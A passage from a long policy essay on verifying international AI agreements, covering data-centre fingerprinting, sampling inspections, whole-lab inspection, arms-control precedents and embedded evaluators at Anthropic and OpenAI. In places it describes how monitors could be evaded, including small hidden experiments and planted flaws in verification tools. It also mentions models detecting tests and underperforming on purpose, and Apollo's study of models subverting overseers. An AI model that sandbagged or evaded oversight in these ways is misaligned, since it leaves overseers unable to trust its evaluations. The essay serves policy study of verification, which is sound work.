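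A developer could show inspectors one program and run another. Cankaya's proposed system is meant to catch this without revealing the developer's secrets. It builds on an earlier proposal by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, to record everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The procedure would go roughly as follows:

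1. Devices on the data centre's cables calculate a hash, or short fingerprint, of all the data that passes through. The foreign government receives only the fingerprints.
2. The owner stores the data itself, or keeps a way to reproduce it exactly.
3. Later, the foreign government picks some fingerprints at random, and the owner has to bring the matching data to a sealed facility on the site. Data that someone had altered would no longer match.
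4. Inside, computers that each side trusts separately run the same work again and compare the result with the record.
5. If the computers agree, a very short verdict leaves the facility.

Random sampling makes this affordable. If a share f of the jobs breaks the rules and inspectors check n jobs, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If one job in 1,000 is forbidden, inspectors who check 3,000 jobs have a 95 per cent chance of catching a violation. If one in a million is forbidden, they need about three million checks for the same chance. Cankaya argues that sampling doesn't have to be perfect, because a single discovery would ruin a government that wants to cheat in secret. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection multiplied by the harm from exposure exceeds the expected gain.

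The system suits inference better than training. When a finished model answers a question, only a modest amount of text has to cross the monitored cables. During training, chips exchange far more data, so inspectors would need either to treat the whole cluster as one sealed unit or to tap much faster cables. Checks on inference would still help with channelling. For example, if a company had secretly increased the number of loops in an approved model, rerunning the approved version would probably produce different text from what crossed the cables.

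None of this is ready to use. IFP, a Washington think tank, reported in August 2026 that barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical AI verification, even by some optimistic counts. Its recommendations include a contest in which teams sign mock agreements about real clusters and win prizes for cheating without getting caught. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that most of the approaches it studied needed years of development, but that physical access to data centres could often make up for missing technology. Governments in a hurry would therefore have to accept more intrusive inspections.

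### Registered plans and unexplained gains

A laboratory registers its research by telling inspectors what it plans to do before it starts. Hospitals and drug companies already submit studies on people for advance approval, though an automated review could be much faster. A regulator could see from the plans which designs the field was moving toward. IFP wants the US government's AI testing centre to publish guidelines that include "preferred capability research pathways that pose less risk", and reviewers could compare the plans with a list of such pathways.

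Registration mainly prevents accidental violations, because someone who intends to break the rules won't register the plan. But if inspectors find an unregistered experiment in a laboratory's logs, the researchers can't easily claim that they misunderstood a technical definition. Scher also warns that nobody can reliably predict what a line of research will lead to. A project to shorten a model's written reasoning in order to save money might end up producing a model that can reason while writing almost nothing down.

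Outside evaluators can also measure a finished model's abilities and check whether the declared chips, data and methods can account for them. Suppose a company declares that it used twice as much computation as before and no new methods, but the new model performs as if it had used six times as much. The unexplained factor of three is equivalent to about 13 months of progress in methods at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, and the company may have made that progress in secret.

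The company may also have done nothing wrong. Researchers are poor at predicting what a given training run will produce, so an honest company's forecast could sometimes be off by a factor of three. A model might also detect the test and perform below its true ability. Scher treats an unexplained gain as a reason to investigate, not as proof of wrongdoing.

Even a very large gain may not reveal the design behind it. Outsiders noticed at once how much GPT-6 Astra could do without written reasoning, and have argued ever since about whether loops were responsible. An inspector with access to the code could have quickly found out whether Astra used loops, but would have needed further experiments to learn how much they contributed.

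### A banned design from idea to product

Suppose an agreement bans models that feed their internal numbers back into themselves for hundreds of steps, and a researcher thinks of a better way to train one. Different checks might catch the design at different stages of its development.

| Stage | At a declared laboratory | In a covert project |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Registration, if the researcher is honest | A colleague who reports it |
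| Small experiments | Code review, if they run on the laboratory's machines | Whistleblowers and intelligence gathering |
| Larger trial | Code review and review of training runs | Records of chip purchases and rentals |
| Full training run | Review of training runs, later backed by reruns | Power use, satellite images and missing chips |
| Finished model | Tests for unexplained gains | None, unless outsiders get access to the model |
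| Everyday use | Random reruns and a list of approved models | Whistleblowers and intelligence gathering |

The checks are weakest during the first two stages, because a researcher can think about a design anywhere and test it on a rented server in a few days. The checks are strongest when a declared laboratory begins a full training run, because it then needs a large cluster and has to submit its code. An agreement is therefore much better at keeping a banned design out of commercial products than at stopping someone from inventing it.

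That may be good enough for most designs, although people could still use the idea if the agreement collapsed. The checks would fail to catch the kind of algorithm Byrnes expects, which might never need enough chips to reach the stages where inspectors are most likely to see it.

### Finding covert projects

Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the best ways to find a covert project. Both are available now. Whistleblowers are especially useful for channelling because someone who works on a project can describe its design, which satellite images can't show.

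The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects because of their reports. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests a similar reward for people who report secret AI projects, along with asylum for them and their families. An engineer in a secret military programme would risk much more than a banker, so money alone might not be enough.

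A large secret project is much more likely to be exposed by an employee than a small one. If each employee independently had a 2 per cent chance of reporting the project in a given year, a project with 50 employees would have a 64 per cent chance of exposure that year. With five employees, the chance would be 10 per cent. Governments choose their most loyal people for secret work, so the true figures could be much lower.

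Intelligence agencies already watch for secret weapons programmes, and they can look for unusual hiring, chip rentals and payments. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the 1970s not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites, and an AI agreement could include a similar promise. But AI research is harder to spot than a missile site, because only the chips and data centres leave much physical trace. Rogue academics' research may be easier to find than a government's, since people who break the rules out of conviction often want to publish.

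The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused country can't refuse. No member has ever demanded one. An AI agreement could copy the provision, but governments may be just as reluctant to make an accusation that might prove wrong.

A state with enough hidden chips could take a banned design through every stage of development without using a declared cluster. One contributor to the discussion of *Additional Research for Plan A* cites a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before allowing for the chance of detection. If that many chips could work together efficiently, they could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in about two hours. Any attempt to channel research therefore still depends on tracing chips, even though counting chips can't reveal which design they are running.

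Inspection can also tempt governments to cheat. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A pointed out that if American and Chinese officials watched each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient algorithm and could run it in secret. The July critic thought this would still be better than the whole world knowing, because the delay was worth having, but gave a 95 per cent probability that human extinction would follow within three years.

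Criminal penalties would deter many people. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level under MIRI's treaty, but calls the figure speculative. Channelling would probably reduce forbidden research by letting researchers take lawful jobs on favoured designs, so that fewer would be tempted to join a secret project. But the lawful work would also maintain their skills and give them a good reason to own chips.

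### When AI systems do the research

Several of these methods assume that people do the research. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills needed to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to keep track of. But AI may come to do much of this research itself. IFP describes an Anthropic project on an open safety problem in which the company's models improved performance by 97 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. IFP also cites a simple forecast by METR that AI will be able to do more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032.

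A covert project could replace most of its staff with copies of one model. The copies would have no travel records or bank accounts for investigators to examine, and no spouses who might inform on them. In the earlier example, cutting the staff from 50 to five reduced the yearly chance of exposure from 64 to 10 per cent, and a project could use automation to make the same cut without slowing its research. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verification, and a worse one if AI systems learn to do the research before an agreement begins. A covert project would then need chips and a copy of a capable model, but hardly any experts. Keeping the weights of such models from leaking would do more to prevent covert research than watching scientists.

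Research is easier to monitor when AI systems do it on declared chips. Everything they do passes through hardware that inspectors can observe, whereas a human researcher can work out an idea away from a computer. Automated classifiers can examine an AI system's instructions, tool use and output for signs of forbidden research. Constant surveillance of a machine also raises fewer legal and moral objections than constant surveillance of an employee.

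Many AI companies already run classifiers of this kind to catch users who want help with weapons or hacking. Proving to a rival government that the classifiers cover everything is harder. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use. Companies already used the underlying technology for 15 of them commercially, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the models itself. A government could therefore use these tools on its own companies long before it could trust a rival government's reports based on them.

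Channelling makes classification harder, because the classifier has to separate permitted research from forbidden research that may look almost the same. Scher mentions the simpler option of stopping AI systems from becoming good at AI research. An agreement might limit code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and require the model to score low on tests of research ability. This would suit a halt, but it fits badly with a slowdown that relies on AI systems for alignment research, since a model that can investigate how another model works can probably also help to improve that model.

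### Deciding what the evidence means

Even with good instruments, people have to decide what a reading means. In Cankaya's system, a rerun might not match the record because the owner lied about the work, or because of a faulty chip, a software error or a stray cosmic ray. The checks won't deter anyone if governments can always blame a malfunction, but the agreement won't last long if they treat every malfunction as cheating. Cankaya cites the mistaken American confidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as an example of what ambiguous evidence can lead to.

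A large system would produce many errors. Suppose inspectors took one power reading a day from each of 100,000 chips that were supposed to run only approved models. An error rate of 3 per cent, the overall rate in Gargiulo's experiment, would produce about 3,000 false alarms a day. Repeated readings would help only if the errors were random, but a legitimate program that looks like training today will probably look like training tomorrow.

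Cankaya proposes that the parties test the system beforehand to learn how often harmless faults occur and what causes them. They would also agree on a series of steps for investigating an anomaly, each requiring more disclosure, until they could attribute it to error or to cheating. The owner might first supply the records for one job, then let both sides' computers repeat it, and finally let a joint team examine the machines. Governments would agree on these steps much more easily before either had anything to hide.

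This would work well for disputes about facts, such as whether a laboratory ran a particular program. Under channelling, governments would also argue about whether a design that both sides can see is dangerous. In the AI 2040 scenario, for example, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on an AI that keeps learning while in use. American regulators want to ban it, Chinese regulators think it is fine, and the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until China gives way.

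A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan objects that handling cases one at a time is no procedure at all, and doubts that governments would give each other kill switches for their chips without knowing how they would settle smaller disputes. The World Trade Organization, by comparison, has a dispute system meant to reach results that power alone would not. A defender of the plan replies that the case-by-case approach would still improve on the present situation, and invites the critic to propose something better.

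Such a procedure can fail, as it has in trade. The WTO's appeals body stopped functioning in 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. An American or Chinese government that expected to lose could do the same to an AI panel.

A less ambitious procedure might last longer. When one side challenged a design, the developer would suspend the training run for a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, while a joint technical panel examined the design. The rest of the data centre would continue with approved work. Each side would get only a few challenges a year, so neither could use them to hold back the other's industry. If the panel failed to agree, the presidents would still have to settle the matter, but they would have the panel's findings and the disputed model would not yet exist.

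## Foreign researchers and inspectors inside laboratories

Devices that could verify AI research without exposing company secrets are years away, so a government that wanted to check a rival's research soon would have to send people. The July critic wanted Americans and Chinese to be constantly present in each other's laboratories. Their role there matters because inspectors need different access and skills from research partners.

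### Three jobs

Foreign researchers or inspectors inside a laboratory could check whether the company is obeying the agreement, assess its claims about a design, or work with its staff on alignment.

Inspectors need wide access to check compliance. A company that breaks a rule will do it where it thinks nobody is looking, so inspectors have to be the ones who choose which files to open and whom to question. They don't need to be great researchers, because a competent engineer with some training as an investigator can recognise a banned loop in a program or notice that a project uses more chips than are justified in its paperwork. Citizens of a rival country suit this job well because they have a strong reason to look hard.

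Judging a design requires narrower but deeper access. If a company says its new model's reasoning will stay readable at ten times the size, an assessor can ignore most of the company's messages but needs the weights, the versions saved during training, and enough chips to run experiments. Few people can do this well, and many of them work for the companies. Rivals also have reason to exaggerate faults, so the panel should include people from neither country.

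Joint alignment work requires the least access, since the researchers can use a shared model in a separate building. The researchers' independence hardly matters while both sides want the method to work. But a visiting researcher who spends two years on a design will have friends in the laboratory and a stake in the result, and shouldn't sit on the panel that approves it.

| Job | Access | Skill | Independence |
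|---|---|---|---|
| Check compliance | Code, logs, messages, staff and machines, chosen by the inspector | Engineering and investigation | From the company and its government |
| Judge a design | Weights, saved versions, training data and chips for experiments | Research at the frontier | From the company and its competitors |
| Joint alignment work | A shared model and shared chips | Research at the frontier | Little, unless the researcher later judges the work |

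### Whole-lab inspection

In August 2026, AI Frontiers published a proposal for the first job, called whole-lab inspection. It would work roughly like this:

1. The United States and China admit each other's inspectors to their leading AI companies and data centres.
2. The companies give the inspectors read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips are doing. The inspectors can see about as much as the company's head of security but can't change anything.
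3. The inspectors direct AI agents, either the company's own or outside ones they trust, to search this material for possible violations.
4. They start with the jobs that use the most computing power, and check whether each one is research into greater capability.
5. They question employees about anything suspicious and examine the machines in person.

Suppose the agreement bans models that feed their internal numbers back into themselves for hundreds of steps. An inspector notices a job running on 2,000 chips labelled "memory optimisation", opens the code, and finds that the output of the last layer is fed back into the first. The inspector then looks up the earlier, smaller runs, reads the team's messages about them, and asks the engineer who started the job to explain it.

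The proposal is much less detailed about what happens next. AI Frontiers suggests that if either country withdrew access, the other could impose export controls or sabotage chip suppliers or training runs. Those would be drastic responses to an engineer refusing to talk or a log file going missing, so the governments would also need milder steps, such as suspending the disputed computing job while a joint panel reviews it.

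### Does it need new technology?

AI Frontiers argues that inspectors could verify quite detailed restrictions without any new inventions. Most AI companies, it says, already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and constantly save logs of their experiments. The argument is largely right about access, since opening these systems to an inspector mostly requires granting permissions.

Reading all of a laboratory's records is harder. Suppose a company has 3,000 technical staff, and each produces 50 messages, code changes and experiment records a day. An inspector reading one a minute could read 480 in an eight-hour day, so the daily total of 150,000 would require more than 300 inspectors. If software passed on only the most suspicious 1 per cent, three or four inspectors could read them. The scheme therefore depends on the software. Today's language models can do the sorting, but,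 as with AI code review, nobody can yet guarantee that they will catch a well-disguised violation.

The inspectors would also see only what the company had put into its systems. They could compare the logs with the chips and the power use, which would expose a large hidden training run. But an experiment on eight chips in a cluster of 100,000 would use less than 0.01 per cent of the total, far too little to notice. AI Frontiers compares an unapproved training run to a plane trying to take off without air-traffic control noticing. The comparison is fair for large runs, but the small experiments in which researchers try out new designs would be much easier to hide.

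Whole-lab inspection also would not show which designs deserve approval, because an inspector who confirms that a company used its declared recipe still doesn't know whether the resulting model will be honest.

### Would the secrets leak anyway?

One objection to admitting a rival government's inspectors is that a company would give up a great deal of secrecy. AI Frontiers replies that companies have little secrecy to lose, because employees move between companies, publish their research and discuss breakthroughs on internal messaging systems, and a determined state can bribe insiders or hack company systems.

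If secrets escape that easily, forbidden methods will also reach covert projects easily, which would weaken any restrictions on research. The argument is also incomplete, because it matters how quickly secrets escape. At the rate of algorithmic progress Ho and colleagues estimated, a rival whose stolen methods are a year out of date needs almost three times as much computation for the same result. Resident inspectors who passed on what they saw could shorten that delay from a year to a day.

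Anthropic evidently thinks it still has secrets worth keeping. The evaluation group METR studied the company from the inside in the autumn of 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could speed up other developers. The redactions are evidence against the idea that competitors already know everything, though not conclusive evidence, because a company loses little by redacting too much.

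Letting foreign researchers and inspectors into laboratories would also hurt the leading company most, because it would reveal more than it learned. This may not matter much while an agreement holds both sides to the same limit on capability, but it would matter a lot if the agreement collapsed.

### At the gates of the missile plants

The United States and the Soviet Union tried resident inspection under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side could station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's factories. From July 1988, American inspectors lived at Votkinsk, Russia, where a plant had assembled the banned SS-20, and Soviet inspectors lived near Magna, Utah, where a Hercules plant had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. Both groups stayed until May 2001.

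The Votkinsk plant still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. Its first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20, so American inspectors patrolled the fence and checked every departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. In March 1990, during a dispute over an American X-ray scanner, Soviet officials sent out missiles that the inspectors had not scanned. The two governments agreed on how to use the scanner, and the inspectors stayed. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

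This is good evidence that rival powers can tolerate each other's inspectors for years, and that a serious dispute needn't end the arrangement. AI Frontiers argues that countries whose inspectors counted warheads by hand can surely check work logs in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen. But the American inspectors at Votkinsk were stationed at the gate, with no right to enter the workshops or read the engineers' notes. They didn't need that access, because a missile is many metres long and has to leave by road or rail. Inspectors at a laboratory's gate couldn't detect a new training method this way, because a researcher can leave with it memorised.

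The treaty eventually failed over a cruise missile that no inspector at Votkinsk could have seen, because a different company had developed it. Russia was accusedby the United States in 2014 of testing the missile, which the treaty banned, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

### Inside the nuclear plants

The United States has more experience with inspectors who can move freely around a site. As Scher notes, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Each plant usually has at least two, who walk around without an escort, read the plant's records and attend its meetings. The commission moves them to another site after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff.

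In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple into the lid of the reactor. Only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held in the high-pressure cooling water. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors were at the plant. The inspectors knew about some of the signs, including rust particles that kept clogging air filters, but didn't work out what they meant.

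The failure is a discouraging example for AI, although it doesn't prove the programme ineffective, because nobody can count the accidents its inspectors prevented. The inspectors had legal authority, a host from their own country, and a machine based on physics that engineers understood well. An inspector in an AI laboratory would have to interpret much stranger signs, such as a model's reasoning becoming 20 per cent shorter for no obvious reason.

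### Keeping inspectors competent

The advisers who worked under David Lilienthal in 1946 expected this kind of problem. They thought that a job spent only policing other people's work would not attract good scientists, and that anyone who took it would soon fall behind the people they were policing. They wanted the international authority to do nuclear research as well as run the dangerous plants, so that its staff would be among the first to understand a new route to a bomb. Giving the authority the sole legal right to run those plants would also simplify inspection, because an inspector who found one elsewhere wouldn't have to work out what its owner intended.

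Nobody has tested this idea. The United States took a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it. But the worry about inspectors' competence applies at least as strongly to AI, where methods change within months. An inspector who left research at the end of 2025 would have had no experience of the full-bandwidth transformer, which appeared in August 2026.

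The remedy has a drawback in a slowdown, because an institute has to do frontier research to keep its inspectors' skills current. A reasonable compromise might be to rotate inspectors between 18 months in a company and 18 months in a joint alignment laboratory, so that filling 40 inspection posts would take 80 people. Enough people have the skills, but it may be hard to persuade them to take a government salary.

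### Hosts with something to hide

In January 1991, American and British experts visited four Soviet biological institutes. The institutes belonged to Biopreparat, which officially did civilian research but ran a large part of a secret weapons programme, in breach of a treaty the Soviet Union had signed in 1972. The visitors knew what to look for because Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, had defected to Britain in 1989.

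Ken Alibek, then Biopreparat's deputy head, later described how officials prepared for the visitors by removing incriminating equipment and coaching the staff, then used up their time with speeches and long meals. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the visitors entered a dark room where the lights supposedly didn't work, and when one of them took out a torch, the hosts tried to stop him using it. An employee at an institute in Siberia mentioned work on smallpox, a virus the Soviet Union was supposed to keep only in Moscow, but more senior hosts then denied that this work was happening.

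The visitors went home convinced that the weapons programme existed, though the Soviet government went on denying it and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged it only in 1992. The visitors had a defector's account to guide them, and their hosts could not move the explosion chambers and enormous fermenters. An AI company, by contrast, could move a forbidden project to another server in an afternoon.

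A Soviet team that included Alibek toured American sites that December. Alibek saw no sign of a weapons programme, but officials in Moscow wanted a report saying there was one. The three countries agreed on further visits in 1992, but these broke down within a few years over access to Russian military sites and the protection of commercial secrets.

Resident inspectors would be harder to fool than visiting ones, because the hosts would have to keep up the pretence every day. If the hosts have a 0.5 per cent chance of letting something slip on any given day, an inspector has about a 2.5 per cent chance of catching a slip during a five-day visit and a 71 per cent chance over a year of 250 working days. These figures assume that the inspector recognises the slip, which inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant failed to do.

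### METR at Anthropic

AI companies have recently begun to admit outsiders for longer periods. None of these outsiders represents a rival state, so their access shows what companies allow fairly friendly visitors. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The company gave six METR employees equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can make them remove confidential information.

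Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's assessment, published on 5 November, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half people worked on it full time for eleven weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

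METR had a cooperative host and spent about half a person-year on the work, but its estimate still spanned more than a factor of two. This uncertainty remained even though METR saw the evidence it couldn't publish. METR reports that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also quite unsure what to make of it. An inspector would face the same difficulty, with a less helpful host, in deciding whether a company had secretly made, say, 50 per cent more progress than its declared methods could explain.

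Deeper access may also give evaluators more information that they can't make public. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, METR said that no other redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. The two reports addressed different questions, so they are only loosely comparable. But redaction would not help a company under a treaty, because the inspectors would report to their own government, and the company would most want to keep the information from that government.

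### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups that would work inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explain the terms for those two groups, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for the others in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

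| Assessor | What it studies | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their overseers, and whether the safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, saved versions, training data and monitoring records |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Interpretability researchers work with OpenAI's staff, who are the main audience |
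| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar faults | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models with their raw chains of thought |

These investigations are useful, but OpenAI keeps a good deal of control over them. It approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant their requests for more access, although Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap for channelling, because a company can abandon a design most easily before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have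 caught the July attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Under these rules, an employee who wanted to report a forbidden experiment would probably keep quiet.

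In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

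Whole-lab inspection would give Chinese officials the internal messages that OpenAI has withheld from friendly researchers. A government could force a company to share what it won't volunteer. But companies' current practice is a poor guide to how such inspections would go, because nobody has tried anything close to them.

### Inspectors who get too close

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people, its access depends on Anthropic's goodwill, and its staff are too close to the companies' staff. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw.

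Anthropic agrees that evaluators should be independent, which it defines as holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. This definition covers financial ties better than friendships. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, only free use of the company's models. Gyges is right about authority, since a company can end an arrangement it started voluntarily, but the flat no still seems too strong. METR was willing to make two public statements that are hard to make about a host: that Anthropic's research was accelerating and that the company had removed most of the best evidence.

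Foreign inspectors would solve part of this. A Chinese official in San Francisco is less likely to share a flat with Anthropic's engineers, and a treaty would give the official a right of access that the company could not withdraw. But inspectors abroad depend on their hosts for visas, housing and safety. Their own governments may also prefer to overlook a small violation if reporting it could wreck the agreement.

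Rotating inspectors regularly makes them harder for a company to capture, but also less expert. If learning a company's code takes six months, an inspector spends a quarter of a two-year posting learning it, compared with about 7 per cent of a seven-year posting. The nuclear commission's long postings may therefore suit AI better than short ones, if inspectors from different agencies work in pairs.

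### Inspectors who spy

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four risks of working with a rival. Joint safety research could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, or expose other sensitive information. It could also give the rival a chance to do deliberate harm, for example by building a hidden flaw into a verification tool and later using that flaw to fake compliance. The paper warns that inspectors in a data centre could learn a lot about its hardware, including the hardware's weaknesses.

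A skilled person with inside access can find weaknesses in a laboratory's security. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities, which Anthropic could then repair. An intelligence officer posing as an inspector would have reported them to their own agency instead.

Bucknall and colleagues mention a partial remedy from the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Inspectors in AI laboratories could likewise use agreed software on the host's machines and take no copies away. The host would want a record of every search, to check that the inspectors weren't collecting trade secrets. But a cheating host could also use the record to learn which project the inspectors suspected. A third party might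 keep the record sealed unless one side made a formal complaint.

### What nobody in the building can see

Whole-lab inspection covers only the leading companies, so it would miss secret data centres and small groups elsewhere. Even in an inspected company, researchers can discuss a forbidden idea on a walk. Scher suggests secure workplaces without personal devices for the riskiest research. This would stop people from recording ideas on their phones, though they could still remember them.

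As AI systems take over more of the work, inspectors will learn less by watching employees. A researcher may give a thousand agents one instruction in the morning and read their summary in the evening. The agents' logs would be complete but far too long for a person to read, so inspectors would again depend on software.

On the other hand, resident inspectors give employees someone to report violations to. Pasechnik had to leave his country to describe his work, but an engineer in a laboratory with a resident inspector would need only a private conversation. Scher notes that inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have the right to interview a facility's staff, and suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee such interviews to prevent misconduct. That would protect people from abuse by foreign officials, but it would deter anyone who wanted to report their own government.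 Inspectors should be able to hold at least some interviews without the host government's officials present, perhaps with a lawyer the employee chooses.

### Working together on alignment

Joint research has better prospects, partly because much of it already happens. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, as Bucknall and colleagues report, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner on Americans' AI safety papers. Most of this work takes place in universities rather than at the companies that have the best models.

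They compared four areas of possible cooperation and judged verification methods and shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, to be the least risky. They were more worried about shared infrastructure and methods of testing models. Testers look for ways to draw out a model's best performance, and a rival can use the same techniques to improve its own systems. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" is useful to testers, but it also made models much better at many tasks.

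These expert judgements aren't based on measurements, and the paper doesn't consider the benefits of cooperation. It also doesn't assess joint work on training aligned models, which the July critic's visiting researchers would presumably do. Such work may well be riskier than any of the four areas. The paper's example of a safety technique that also raised performance is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer.

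In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both sides benefited from fewer accidents, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away anything important about the weapons. A method of monitoring AI agents that worked on any company's model might be similarly safe to share, but a training method tuned to one company's best model would not be.

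Bucknall and colleagues also discuss an international research cluster, which could serve as a testing ground for verification devices. It would suit channelling quite well, because researchers from both countries could run trials of favoured designs there on models that each side was willing to let the other see. Inspectors between postings could join them. The main drawback is that a method developed on modest shared models might fail on the companies' best ones, so a few researchers would eventually have to test it inside the laboratories.

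### The two governments' talks

Official cooperation is at a much earlier stage. The American and Chinese governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, the governments agreed to start another dialogue. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and incident channel followed in September. None of these agreements gives either country the right to send inspectors or researchers into the other's laboratories.

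In July, Sheehan (2026) wrote in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that binding, enforceable agreements were probably not possible yet. He recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for its own sake and shares some of what it learns about threats and testing. He would probably share a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, even with an adversary. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, but the principle is sensible. Sheehan doesn't expect talks between the two countries to make either side trust the other, but he thinks officials can at least tell from them whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk.

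He also warns against loosening American controls on chip exports in return for more safety work from China, because half-hearted work would achieve little. This may be too strict for a channelling agreement. A country that gives up a profitable design will probably want something in return, and the inspectors' job is to check whether it has given the design up.

Inspections can begin quickly once leaders want them. American and Soviet inspectors took up their posts less than seven months after the two leaders signed the INF Treaty, although the Soviet Union had resisted inspections on its territory for decades. In 1988 each country also invited the other's scientists to measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. This Joint Verification Experiment helped them agree on how to check compliance with a limit on test explosions that they had signed in 1974 but did not ratify until 1990.

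An AI version could start in each country with one cluster that held no valuable secrets. The host would plant a few violations, such as a training run that used a banned design under a false label, and the visitors would have two weeks to find them. Both governments would learn how often inspectors miss violations before having to rely on inspections.

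## Who may know the results

An inspector who spends a year in a laboratory will learn its best methods, and an agreement has to settle who else may learn them. The July critic would limit advanced knowledge to researchers with a security clearance. Investigators would check that each applicant lives a stable life, isn't a political extremist and can't easily be blackmailed. The applicant would also sign a document accepting that passing the knowledge on is a serious crime. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, by contrast, would publish almost everything except the models' weights.

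The critic thinks that technology has advanced mostly because people gave their ideas away. Google published the transformer, for example, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. If the critic is right, the best available way to slow progress is to stop researchers from sharing their findings, and even confining OpenAI's discoveries to OpenAI would help. The AI Futures Project worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. It expects officials to choose badly if they choose between designs in private, advised mainly by the companies they regulate.

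The critic cites as precedents the American limits on what experts may publish about military radar, which date from the Second World War, and the stricter rules for nuclear weapons. These show that a government can restrict technical knowledge for decades. But most people with that knowledge worked for governments or their contractors, while AI researchers are used to publishing and many of their methods are already public. Vetting also fails sometimes. British officials cleared the physicist Klaus Fuchs for the wartime bomb project, and he passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949.

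### Plan A's four options

The AI Futures Project considers four arrangements. It wants each government to be able to verify the deal without trusting the other, the weights to be safe from foreign spies, and the public to keep access to leading models.

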